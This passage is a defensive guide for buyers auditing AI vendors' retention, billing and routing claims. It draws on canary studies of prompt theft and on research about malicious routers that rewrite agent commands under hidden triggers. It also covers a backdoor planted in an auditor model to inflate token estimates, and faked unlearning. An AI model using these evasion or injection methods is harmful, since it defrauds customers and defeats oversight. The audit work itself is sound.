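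The person whose data is at stake may not control how long it is kept. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, points out that when a legal application reaches a model through an API, the application's provider, not the lawyer, chooses the retention period. The ARDC also treats abuse-monitoring logs as separate from the model's own retention setting.

A vendor's suppliers also keep copies of data, and the buyer may never have heard of these suppliers. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a security incident at Fireworks AI, a model host, that exposed some conversations with the AI assistant in Notion, a note-taking product. Routers, which forward requests to models, keep records too. OpenRouter, for example, does not delete its activity logs on request, so a buyer should find out what those logs contain before sending anything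 sensitive.

A promise not to train on data is much weaker than a promise not to keep it. OpenRouter lists some hosts that don't train on customers' prompts but store them, for example to detect abuse or meet legal obligations.

### Whether misuse monitoring needs stored text

In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all conversations with its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, for 30 days. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the rule applied to business customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an adviser to such companies, who said many had an "almost allergic reaction" to the rule. Some executives feared that the labs would learn from their data and build competing products, although both Anthropic and OpenAI say they don't train on enterprise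 customers' data.

The argument for storing requests is that some misuse can't be detected from a single one. Someone planning an attack can split it into innocent-looking questions, spread them over several accounts, or keep rephrasing a forbidden request until it gets past a filter. A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests can't detect these patterns. The same problem arises when an AI agent keeps acting after the user has told it to stop, since the evidence is in the sequence of events.

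OpenAI accepts this argument but denies that its staff need to see the text. On 19 August 2026 it said it would continue to offer ZDR for its frontier models, and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer's past requests stay on infrastructure that the customer controls, and automated checks look for patterns across them. OpenAI receives the type and severity of any suspected misuse, but not the text. The customer can investigate with its own records and decide whether to share them in an appeal. OpenAI was also developing a version in which OpenAI stores the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Its documentation now lists ZDR with Private Safety Processing as a separate setting.

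A day after OpenAI's announcement, news broke that Anthropic would relax its own rule. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a programme planned for the autumn, would require companies with ZDR policies to keep the data on their own servers or with specified cloud providers. Until it was ready, eligible companies could use Fable 5 and 5.1 without Anthropic retaining anything.

So both companies were moving towards a system in which somebody stores the text but the vendor has no readable copy, which makes "zero retention" a slightly odd name. This also weakens safety, because flagged conversations are harder to check. A vendor's own investigator could read one and see that a supposed attack was a chemistry lesson, or that a supposed chemistry lesson was an attack. With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI has to rely on the category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more, and a customer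 who is misusing the model has no reason to. The announcement gives no detection rate or false alarm rate, so readers can't tell from it whether the system catches as much misuse as stored logs would.

A customer can inspect the history on its own servers, but it can't tell from that whether OpenAI made another copy. Confidential computing, in which hardware restricts what the vendor's own software can read, might provide evidence about this.

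### When a court overrides deletion

In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in The New York Times's copyright case against the company. The order applied even to ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, even though OpenAI's policy was to erase them within 30 days. The duty to preserve new data ended in late September 2025.

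OpenAI said the order didn't affect API customers with ZDR, since it had no logs of their requests to preserve. "We delete after 30 days" and "we never store" are therefore very different claims in practice. A court can turn the first into indefinite storage without any dishonesty by the vendor, while the second leaves much less to preserve. But OpenAI would still have held some data from ZDR customers who had uploaded files or used another feature that stores data. A new order could also require a vendor to start recording, so even ZDR depends on what the law allows.

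### Running a canary test

A buyer can't inspect a vendor's disks, but it can plant something in a prompt and watch for anyone using it. This canary test needs careful planning, or nobody will be able to interpret its alarms.

1. **Make each canary unique.** It can be a long random web address on a domain that the tester owns, or a key to an empty cloud account. The tester sends it in exactly one request and records the time, model, router, host and privacy setting.
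2. **Control the place where its use would show.** The tester runs the web server or the cloud account and logs every visit. The account should contain nothing and give the key no power to create anything, since a thief will probably try.
3. **Make the text ordinary.** A configuration file or bug report is a natural place for a link or a key. The tester switches off web browsing and doesn't ask the model to open the link, because a tool that follows instructions would otherwise look like a leak.
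4. **Keep controls at home.** The tester makes some canaries and never sends them, and sends others through the same software to a model on its own machine. If anyone uses one of these, the leak is on the tester's side. Email scanners and chat programs that preview links are common culprits.
5. **Spread the requests over time.** Suppose a thief copies everything for two hours a week. A hundred canaries sent at one random moment have about a 1% chance of falling in that window, but one canary an hour for a week is sure to catch it.
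6. **Wait.** Some thieves try a key within hours, while other readers take weeks or months.
7. **Trace the route.** The unique canary identifies the request, but several companies may have handled that request, and any of them could have leaked it.

Tracing works best if the tester plans for it by crossing routers with hosts. In this invented example, the tester has sent 200 canaries along each of four routes:

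| Route | Canaries that somebody used |
|---|---|
| Router A to host 1 | 9 |
| Router A to host 2 | 0 |
| Router B to host 1 | 11 |
| Router B to host 2 | 0 |

All 20 are from routes that end at host 1. If the choice of host made no difference, each would have had an even chance of landing on either host, and the chance of all 20 landing on host 1 would be about one in a million. This assumes the 20 are independent, which they wouldn't be if one thief had taken them in a single batch. The source could also be a supplier that works only for host 1, rather than host 1 itself.

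Even a well-traced canary answers a narrower question than "Did the vendor keep my data?"

| What the tester sees | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone opens the link within seconds | A system on the route read the text and acted on it | Whether anyone stored it |
| Someone opens the link days later | Someone stored at least the link | Whether they stored the rest of the prompt |
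| Someone tries the key | Someone read the key | Whether the host stored it or a thief copied it in passing |
| Nothing happens | Very little | Whether someone stored the prompt and left it alone |

### What two million canaries found

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes by far the largest test of this kind. HD Moore is chief research officer at Dragos, a cybersecurity company specialising in industrial systems. Between July and November 2026, his team sent widely used AI services nearly two million prompts, each with its own links and credentials.

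KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) describes how Dragos also mapped the paths of requests. Each request contained a link to an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address and the time. The team also sent slightly broken requests to trigger error messages. Each router wraps the error message it receives from the next company in its own, so the layers of the final message reveal the chain of companies. The team traced about 2,000 routes this way, several hundred of which included a system it couldn't identify.

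Intruders had breached at least three hosting companies, and none knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. The researchers had sent the host with the largest breach a couple of hundred keys for Amazon's cloud service during a few short windows in late October, each in a single request. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the attacker stole every request from those windows, including some that the host had rejected before any model ran. The attacker tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for more secrets and tried to add users to keep access. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, adds that the hosts were processing real customers' requests alongside the bait, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

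Dragos takes the rejected requests as a sign that the attacker copied traffic as it entered the host's system, before it reached a model or a log. KBY Technologies notes that this is an interpretation, not a confirmed cause. If it is right, the host could have fully honoured its retention policy and still lost every prompt. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR flag. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. ZDR failed to protect the customers in these thefts, but the thefts alone don't show that a host broke its promise.

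Some sellers on an open marketplace, where they compete to run models at the lowest price, could read customers' prompts without breaking in. They switched on request logging and collected the prompts that passed through. These sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. One of the planted keys this person tried had come through a different router, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator later told Dragos that it had stopped doing so. Another seller was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

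The evidence most relevant to zero data retention (ZDR) promises concerns a Chinese AI lab that Dragos doesn't name. Between July and October, the lab's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or ZDR. The flags evidently gave no protection, even when the customer had sent the request to an American host that resold the lab's models. The two-thirds figure applies only to flagged prompts that reached this lab's models.

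Opening a link does not prove that anyone kept it, but some of the links were opened days or weeks after the prompt. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that automated scrapers returned two or three days after a request, whichever router had carried it. Twenty-four days after one prompt, somebody posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and within two minutes three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted it must have got the complete link another way. A tester should never show a vendor the whole canary, because this inference would then be impossible.

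Dragos concludes that the person was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. That may well be true, but the evidence doesn't quite establish it, because a log of only the links from each prompt would have been enough. The difference hardly matters for a strict ZDR promise, since a link is part of the prompt, but it would matter a great deal to a customer trying to work out how much else had leaked.

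### What the companies did next

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (22 November 2026) announced that the company had removed three hosts and withdrawn zero data retention (ZDR) status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one host's offering of one model). Some of the 125 were included as a precaution, so not all are proven violations. OpenRouter notified all customers who might have been affected and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It now requires assurances and validation before restoring ZDR status, and is adapting the canary method to run its own continuous checks.

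OpenRouter hadn't named the three hosts by 1 December. Citing a social media post, Miller (2026) says in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that they were "apparently" Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. Even if that is correct, they may not be the three hosts that had intruders, since neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has said whether the two groups are the same. OpenRouter's announcement links to notices from Together AI, Phala and Novita. According to Faisal, Together's leak involved five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. The leak resulted from a test collection and a careless commit.

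MiniMax, a Chinese developer of AI models, gave the most informative reply. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, summarises MiniMax's notice of 24 November. MiniMax's security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically visited some of them. OpenRouter had identified some of these requests as zero data retention (ZDR). MiniMax says it recorded only web and network addresses and found no sign, in the requests it checked, that prompts or answers had otherwise reached third parties. It has switched off the mechanism on the forwarding paths it has confirmed and deleted the addresses from its logs.

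This resembles what Dragos found at the unnamed lab, but Dragos hasn't said that the lab is MiniMax. MiniMax's explanation is plausible for the automatic visits, because security software often checks links for malware. But it amounts to admitting that MiniMax stored part of the text of ZDR requests. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told users of three of them to treat any secret they had sent as exposed.

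### How far the findings reach

Dragos tested routes through routers, marketplaces and hosting companies as well as large providers. The thefts and broken flags in the published accounts come mostly from the longer routes. The accounts don't show that OpenAI or Anthropic kept prompts from a customer with a direct ZDR agreement, and the two-thirds figure isn't an estimate of the risk to such a customer. Dragos considers a direct contract with the company that runs the model the option with the least exposure.

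The direct routes also produced some visits. The anoni.net article mentions large American providers that came back to open links after a request. In one case, a provider was still visiting a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service. This isn't evidence of a broken promise, because a search service has a legitimate reason to visit web pages and the published accounts don't show that the request carried a ZDR flag. But a tester who stopped monitoring the link after a month would have missed the later visits.

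A zero data retention (ZDR) flag binds only the company that receives it, so it may provide little assurance when a request passes through several companies. Tangle, a small gateway, is unusually frank about this in its documentation, *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)*. It excludes independent operators from its ZDR routes because they report their own supplier and Tangle can't verify where a request really goes. For the remaining hosts, it relies on verified agreements to delete data, but it is much easier to verify that an agreement exists than that a host keeps to it.

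### What silence is worth

A canary reveals storage only if someone acts on it where the tester can see. The chance that a single canary raises an alarm is therefore a product:

> P(alarm) = P(someone keeps the prompt) × P(someone uses the canary, given that they kept it) × P(the tester sees the use)

Suppose a vendor keeps every prompt, and someone acts on one in 1,000 of them in a way the tester can see. The chance that 1,000 canaries all stay silent is

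> (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.37

A vendor that kept everything would have about a 37% chance of passing the test. The tester would need about 3,000 canaries to cut that chance to 5%. If Dragos had spread its two million prompts evenly over its 2,000 routes, each route would have carried about 1,000, so even a study that large could easily have missed such a vendor on any single route.

If no canary is ever triggered, that result is equally consistent with a vendor that deletes everything and one that keeps everything on a disk nobody reads. Adding more canaries cannot distinguish between the two.

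The test may also become less informative as it becomes better known. If a company stops its systems from opening links in customers' prompts but continues to store the prompts, a repeat of the Dragos study would show an improvement even though retention had not changed. MiniMax's repair would stop link canaries from triggering on the affected paths whether or not its other records were clean, so OpenRouter's "validation" needs to include more than another canary test. A host might also learn to recognise fake keys. Varying the bait helps, because a scraper may look only for links and a thief only for passwords.

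These canaries are almost useless for checking whether a vendor trains on prompts, because a model is unlikely to memorise a string it has seen once. A buyer should instead use hidden marks like those of Li and colleagues. Such a mark has to recur across dozens of prompts, which breaks the rule of one canary per request, so the retention and training tests need separate prompts.

### Deleting data from a trained model

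If a vendor has trained a model on a customer's data, deleting the files doesn't remove what the model learned from them. A vendor may offer machine unlearning, which means adjusting the finished model so that it behaves as though it had never seen the data. The easiest way to make unlearning look successful is to train the model to refuse questions about the data. The knowledge may still be in the weights, and a reworded question or a little further training could bring it out.

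The proper standard of comparison is exact retraining, in which the vendor retrains the model from the same starting point on the same data, minus the documents to be deleted. This produces a model that never saw those documents, a baseline that ordinary membership inference lacks.

An audit would go roughly as follows. The vendor trains a model with the documents, applies its unlearning method, and separately retrains several models without them, changing only the random choices made during training. The auditor gives all the models passages from the deleted documents and measures how often each model continues them correctly. The spread among the retrained models shows how much variation to expect from chance alone. Here are some invented results:

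| Model | Passages continued correctly |
|---|---|
| Original, trained with the documents | 62% |
| Retrained without them, five runs | 18% to 23% |
| Adjusted with method A | 41% |
| Adjusted with method B | 21% |
| Adjusted with method C | 3% |

Method A fails this check because it leaves much of the material behind, while Method B passes. Method C also fails, although its score of 3% may look like the most thorough deletion. A model that had never seen the documents would still guess about a fifth of the passages, so the lower score suggests that the vendor suppressed those passages in particular. An outsider could use the gap to work out which documents someone had asked to delete.

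Method B could still fail on other questions, so the auditor should rephrase the passages and ask about facts in them. The auditor should also train the adjusted model briefly on related text to see whether it recovers the material faster than the retrained models learn it. This requires the weights, or at least permission to fine-tune. The audit also can't detect copies of the knowledge elsewhere, such as in a smaller model that the vendor already trained on the original model's answers.

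A customer outside the company can do much less, because it has no retrained model to compare with. If it marked its documents beforehand, a hidden reply from the model after the supposed deletion would refute the vendor's claim. However, the vendor could prevent such replies by filtering invisible characters out of the model's answers.

Exact retraining is too expensive for a large base model when one customer requests deletion, so the auditor has to test the vendor's unlearning method on smaller models and hope that the results carry over. Retraining a fine-tuned model may take only hours. Removal is easier still if the vendor keeps each customer's fine-tuning in a separate small set of added weights, because deleting every copy of that set returns the model to its earlier state, with no unlearning method to audit. The customer then needs evidence that the vendor deleted the file and its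 backups, as with any other stored data.

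## Checking for undisclosed tools, instructions and intermediaries

A promise to delete a prompt gives little protection if the prompt also goes to a company the buyer has never heard of. In the Dragos study, one router forwarded some of its traffic to an open marketplace without telling customers. A vendor may run hidden searches, code or other models. It may also look up documents in a database or add instructions to the prompt. A router may shorten the prompt or change the answer on its way back.

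Some of this is harmless, but a hidden search can send part of the prompt to a search company that the buyer's contract doesn't cover. A hidden calculator distorts a test of the model, because the buyer credits the model with the tool's work. Hidden steps also add to the bill when the buyer pays by the token.

Vendors hide these steps partly to stop competitors from copying them. According to Sun and colleagues, hiding them also lets a vendor replace a model or tool without changing what customers see. Secrecy also makes it easy for a vendor to skip work that the customer has paid for, such as a web search. Buyers therefore need to check whether any undisclosed tools ran and whether the advertised tools were actually used.

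### Baiting a web search

To test for hidden browsing, the tester sets up a page at a long random web address. The page contains an invented fact, such as the name of an imaginary museum's director. With all tools switched off, the tester sends the model the address and asks who the director is. If the model gives the right name and the tester's server recorded a visit seconds earlier, a tool fetched the page and passed its text to the model.

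A visit without the right name is weaker evidence. The visitor could be a security scanner, like the one MiniMax described, or a link preview in the tester's own software. Its network address may show who operates it, but a vendor can fetch pages through a contractor.

If the log shows no visit, the tester knows only that nobody fetched that page. Many search tools search an index of pages they copied earlier instead of visiting websites when a question arrives, and that index won't include a new page. A lookup in an internal database, such as a collection of licensed news articles, also leaves no trace on the tester's server. To test for a search index, the tester can put the invented fact on an ordinary public page, wait until search engines list it, and then ask the question without giving the address. A correct answer points to retrieval, unless the vendor trained the model after the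 page appeared. This test still wouldn't reveal a database that holds no public web pages.

A server log with no visits is much better evidence against a vendor that claims to have visited the page. Nobody can have an old copy of a page at a brand-new address, so if the bill lists a successful fetch and a working server recorded no visit, the fetch didn't happen.

### Questions the model shouldn't be able to answer

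A model without tools can't know about events after its training data ends. Lin, Wan and colleagues asked models about events from 2021 to 2025, with web search switched off, to help identify them (*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, 2026). A tester looking for hidden search would ask only about events after the stated cutoff that are hard to guess. If each of ten questions had four equally likely answers, a guesser would get them all right about once in a million attempts.

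A perfect score could also mean that the vendor trained the model on newer data without updating the stated cutoff. A correct answer about something that happened the same morning makes that explanation very unlikely, though the answer could come from hidden instructions that include the day's news. Wrong answers don't rule out a search tool that runs only for some questions.

To detect hidden code execution, the tester needs a task that is easy for a program but very laborious for a model, such as computing the SHA-256 hash of a random sentence. This takes thousands of exact steps, and nobody can guess the result. Long multiplication is a poor choice now, because a capable model can work through it in its hidden reasoning. If the right hash comes back and the bill shows only a few hundred output tokens, code almost certainly ran, provided that the vendor reports the token count honestly.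 A wrong hash shows only that no code tool worked on that request, so the vendor may still have one.

The same task can check whether a vendor is really running a tool that the buyer pays for. Sun and colleagues describe a vendor that replaces a live calculator with a cheap approximation, which would return the wrong hash.

### Response times

A slow answer is weak evidence of a hidden web search or second model, because response times vary a great deal without either. In Lin and colleagues' measurements of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the official API took between 2.7 and 122 seconds to answer maths questions, and between 1.4 and 8.3 seconds to answer factual ones. A search that adds a second or two would be hard to notice.

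Lin and colleagues compared services by their coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the response times divided by their mean. On factual questions it was 0.35 for the official API and 0.82 for the least steady of ten commercial routers. That router may have been switching models, or it may have been overloaded. The researchers say that timing alone can't identify the cause, and all their measurements came from one location and included the time spent on automatic retries. One router was steadier than the official API, at 0.18, but that doesn't show that it served the advertised model.

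### Counting the input

Token counts can reveal text added to a prompt. Suppose a tester counts a prompt as 120 tokens on its own machine and the vendor bills for 1,120. If the vendor's count is accurate and the tester used the right tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), something added 1,000 tokens. One marketplace seller in the Dragos study added about that many to every prompt. The extra tokens could be instructions, descriptions of available tools, retrieved documents or formatting.

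Longer prompts help to narrow this down, as these invented figures show.

| Tester's count | Billed if someone adds a fixed block | Billed if the meter multiplies the count |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1,120 | 1,120 |
| 1,200 | 2,200 | 11,200 |
| 12,000 | 13,000 | 112,000 |

A fixed token surplus is consistent with hidden instructions. A proportional surplus is consistent with inflated metering or the wrong tokeniser, although two tokenisers would rarely differ by a factor of nine. A surplus that changes with the subject of the question suggests retrieved documents. None of these patterns is proof, because a dishonest vendor could add 1,000 to every count. A count with no surplus doesn't rule out hidden instructions either, because the vendor may not bill for its own instructions.

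The buyer should also check that the bill follows from the reported counts. Lin and colleagues calculated

> expected cost = (input − cached input) × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price

where cached input is repeated text that the vendor has already processed and usually sells at a discount. For GPT-4o, eight of the ten routers charged exactly the expected amount, one charged 7.6% too much, and another 62.8% too much.

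This check misses a lot because it relies on each router's own token counts. One router's bill matched its counts exactly, but it reported and charged for 365,097 output tokens, 82% more than the 201,060 the official API used on the same questions. Seven of the ten routers also reported no cached input, while the official API reported almost half of the input as cached. The routers may have been keeping the caching discount, or the way they forwarded requests may have prevented caching.

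A router can also save money by dropping the early part of a long conversation, which a chat service normally resends with every new message. To detect this, Lin and colleagues held a 25-turn conversation in which they gave the model an identity and a preference, changed the preference halfway through, and asked about both at the end. They ran it five times on each service. GPT-4o passed every check on the official API, but through one router it passed one of the last two checks in only one run and the other in only two. The router may have cut the conversation or used a weaker model. The comparison with the official API was essential because GPT-4o mini mostly failed the final checks even there, so its failures through a router would have been weak evidence against the router.

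### Instructions that lengthen the answer

A vendor can also raise the bill by making the model write more, in which case the token count is accurate and the answer may still be correct. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of doing this, from a hidden instruction to further training, on four open-weight models. Each made the average answer more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by an average of 1.9 percentage points.

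Their test for such lengthening relies on diminishing returns. A model stops writing when it produces a special end token. The first push towards longer answers makes that token much less likely, but a second push has little further effect. The tester can therefore apply a push of its own and see how much the answer grows:

1. Choose 20 multiple-choice questions and send each one twice, in separate requests. One version includes an added request for a longer answer.
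2. Divide the increase in length by the length of the original answer.
3. Give the question two points if the answer didn't get longer, one point if it grew by 60% or less, and none if it grew by more.
4. Add up the three highest scores. The service fails if the total is at least 3.

The tester doesn't need a trusted copy of the model. To evade the test, a vendor would have to recognise the plain question as part of it. If it recognised only the request for a longer answer and behaved honestly on that, the growth would look even smaller.

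Chen and colleagues simulated vendors that lengthened from none to all of their answers, and the test flagged 85.1% on average. The false alarm rate was 0.02% when the honest model had no added instructions. With the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", the rate averaged 1.8% but reached 7.3% for one of the four models.

The test flagged seven of 15 live services that sold GPT models. Chen and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove deliberate manipulation, and the scores support their caution. Six of the seven scored exactly 3, which two unusual questions out of 20 are enough to produce. All four services that sold GPT-4o mini scored 0, while every flagged service sold a newer GPT model. The researchers set the threshold using open-weight models, and newer GPT models may respond differently to a request for more detail. A buyer whose service is flagged should run the same questions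 on OpenAI's own API before accusing anyone.

### Estimating hidden reasoning

Hidden reasoning can make up the largest part of a bill. In Sun and colleagues' measurements, the ratio of hidden to visible tokens ranged from about 25 for OpenAI's o4-mini to 46 for o3-mini, so 96% to 98% of the output tokens customers paid for were hidden. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact ratios can't be assumed to hold for current models.

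*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the usage record for one maths question sent to o4-mini. OpenAI billed 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 were hidden. A customer can count only the 326 visible tokens and has to trust OpenAI's count of the rest.

The length of the reasoning is hard to predict from the lengths of the question and answer. Sun and colleagues trained a simple neural network to do this, and fewer than 30% of its predictions came within 25% of the true figure. Wang and colleagues' method, PALACE, has a small language model read the text of the question and answer. The auditor trains this model on examples from the vendor that include the full reasoning, with separate adjustments for each type of question. The table shows the results for a version with 1.5 billion parameters.

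| Type of question | Estimates within 33% of the true length | Average error per request | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.4% | 18.4% | 4.8% |
| Maths | 63.8% | 36.5% | 6.7% |
| Coding | 58.4% | 48.5% | 7.8% |
| Medical | 59.7% | 33.6% | 16.7% |

A single estimate is poor grounds for a complaint, because it would be off by more than a third for about 42% of correctly billed coding requests. Over many requests, the errors partly cancel out, so PALACE can detect a large, consistent overcharge. But if a vendor added 4% to every count, the increase would be within the error of the total for all four types of request. Wang and colleagues tested PALACE on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and a related open-weight model, where they could see the true length, so it might do worse on a closed model.

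PALACE assumes that the vendor supplies honest examples. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tampered with some of the examples and created a backdoor in the auditor's model. A harmless-looking phrase in an answer then raised the estimated reasoning length by an average of 247%, so the vendor could have billed for the extra tokens without raising suspicion. Independent examples would prevent this, but the vendor also writes the answers, and rewriting those in a longer style without changing their meaning raised the estimates by 30%.

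Even when all the reasoning is visible, a buyer can't be certain of the token count, because a tokeniser can split the same text in more than one way. Hoque and colleagues tested an audit that allows for this by combining the evidence from many requests. They overstated every tenth count by 10,000 tokens and understated each of the others by 41. This raised the total by 50.85% without triggering an alarm, because the small understatements offset the large overstatements in the audit's running score. A buyer who compared each request with a local count would have noticed the extra 10,000 tokens immediately, so it's worth checking individual requests as well as totals.

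Hoque and colleagues conclude that a reliable audit needs evidence that the vendor doesn't control, such as proof from secure hardware or a rerun of the request by someone else. Until that evidence is available, a buyer can limit output tokens or spending, which caps the loss from an inflated bill but won't show whether a bill is inflated.

### Routers that change commands

When a model works as an agent, an intermediary can do more harm than inflating the bill. The model writes a command, such as one to install a software package, and the buyer's software runs it. A router between the two can substitute a malicious package, and the buyer's software can't detect the change.

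In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They bought access to 28 routers from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the paper, describes the procedure. The researchers connected a coding agent to each router, gave it realistic tasks, and ran every returned command in an isolated environment that recorded network connections and file changes. They counted a router as malicious only if it rewrote a command to run the attacker's code or install the attacker's package. They also let planted credentials pass through each router and watched for anyone using them.

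| What the router did | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into a command | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted key to an Amazon cloud account | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows add up to the 18 routers that later work describes as abusing credentials. The figures don't show that paying for a router makes it safer. One malicious router out of 28 paid ones is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 18%. If paid routers had used the cloud keys as often as free ones did, there would still have been about a 30% chance of finding no cases among the 28.

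Two of the free routers hid their attacks. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests, so a 40-request trial would have found nothing. The other attacked only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval and the project was written in Rust or Go. Other routers may have had triggers that the researchers never set off, so nine is a minimum. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language markets, and it excluded routers sold to large companies, so the rates don't apply to established commercial routers.

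Liu and colleagues also showed how easily an unknown company can end up handling a request. They set up badly secured relay servers as decoys, and other people began sending traffic through them. The decoys handled 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of these sessions, the agent was already running commands without asking for approval. Customers choose only the first router, which can pass requests on to another without their knowledge, so some of these people probably did not know that their code was going through a stranger's server.

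### Tool logs and network controls

Some vendors provide a log of the tools that ran for each request. If a vendor claims that no tools ran and its own log lists a search, the log refutes the claim. Buyers can also compare the log with other evidence, such as the bill or the visits to a test page. But the vendor writes the log and can leave out calls, so an empty log does not prove that no tools ran. Sun and colleagues note that a vendor can also include calls that never took place.

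Network controls give the buyer independent evidence about its own side. If an agent runs on the buyer's machine, the buyer can record every connection it makes and block any that isn't on an approved list. Liu and colleagues tried three such defences on artificial attacks:

- **A strict filter** allowed commands to download only from listed websites and install only listed packages. It stopped every ordinary attack and wrongly blocked 1.0% of harmless commands. An attacker who knew about the filter and used an approved website got past it every time.
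- **An anomaly detector** looked for unusual commands. It caught 89% of simple injections but only about half of the disguised ones, with a false alarm rate of 6.7%.
- **A permanent log** of requests and responses stopped nothing. It would help the buyer work out afterwards which sessions had gone through a bad router.

None of these controls covers the vendor's servers. At its firewall, the buyer sees one encrypted connection to the vendor, whether the vendor answers the question itself or sends it to other companies. The buyer can switch off the vendor's tools and supply its own search and code tools, whose calls it can inspect on its own network. The vendor then has less reason to run other tools on its servers, but it still can.

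Buyers can also avoid outside routers by connecting directly to the developer or running a router themselves. Running their own router gives them more software to protect. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* reports that in March 2026 attackers released two malicious versions of the LiteLLM router that stole credentials from the machines that installed them.

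Liu and colleagues found no major vendor that signs the commands its models write. Signatures, which only the vendor can supply, would let a buyer detect whether a command had been changed on the way. They wouldn't stop a router from copying a password out of a prompt, because the router can read the prompt before it reaches the model. Buyers should keep passwords and keys out of prompts wherever they can, and replace any that have passed through a router they no longer trust.

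## Proofs the vendor can supply

Besides signed commands, a vendor can supply evidence that ties a promise to a particular program, model file or training run, without opening its systems to the buyer. Some of this evidence relies on special chips and some on cryptography, and both kinds advanced in 2026. The buyer's main difficulty is working out exactly what each proof covers.

### Attestation, step by step

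Confidential computing means running a program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a machine whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it. A distant buyer can't see whether a vendor is really using one, so the hardware produces an attestation. The exchange has four steps:

1. While the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a measurement. Changing a single character of the program changes the measurement.
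2. The hardware puts the measurement in a report, along with a public encryption key that belongs to the program. It signs the report with a secret key from the chip, and the chip maker's certificates show that this key is genuine.
3. The buyer's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the builds that the vendor has published.
4. If they match, the buyer's software encrypts the request with the key from the report. Only the measured program holds the matching private key, so nothing else on the route can read the request.

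As an article in ACM Queue explains, this shows the buyer that the connection ends inside real protected hardware, not a software imitation.

A vendor can easily leave out the third step. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) distinguishes switching the protection on from a higher level, where systems that hold data or keys check a machine's attestation before releasing them. If a vendor advertises confidential chips but gives the buyer's software no report to check, the buyer still has to take the vendor's word.

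### Deployed services in 2026

Apple built Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, around this kind of check. *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post introducing the service, starts from the problem that researchers generally can't confirm a promise not to log data. For example, a load balancer (a machine that spreads traffic across servers) might record thousands of requests during troubleshooting.

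Apple keeps a public log of its software releases and can't remove an entry undetected. According to Apple's text, reproduced on the ComputerBase forum, a user's device encrypts the key to its request only for machines whose measurements match a release in that log. Apple could still write a version that stores prompts, but users' devices wouldn't send it anything until Apple had added that version to the log.

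In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes this as the first time it has applied these commitments in other companies' data centres. According to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026), the new machines combine Nvidia's confidential computing on its Blackwell chips, Intel's equivalent for ordinary processors (TDX) and Google's Titan security chip. The original service ran only on Apple's own chips, so the extension shows that a vendor can build such a service from parts other companies sell, although users now rely on more chip makers.

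Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on Google's own chips. At its first release, outsiders could check less of it themselves. Google cited an external auditor's validation of the design and planned deeper independent verification for later. Buyers offered a "confidential" service should therefore ask whether their own software can check each machine or whether they must rely on an auditor's report.

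### Why somebody has to read the code

Attestation "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct," according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of the technology. Suppose a vendor's program contains one line that copies every prompt to a storage server for "quality review". The vendor publishes the program's measurement, which begins 7f3a. The chip measures the running program and reports the same value, so the buyer's software confirms the match and sends a confidential contract. Every step of the attestation has worked, and the vendor has kept the contract. The attestation would look the same if the line sent the prompt to a search company instead.

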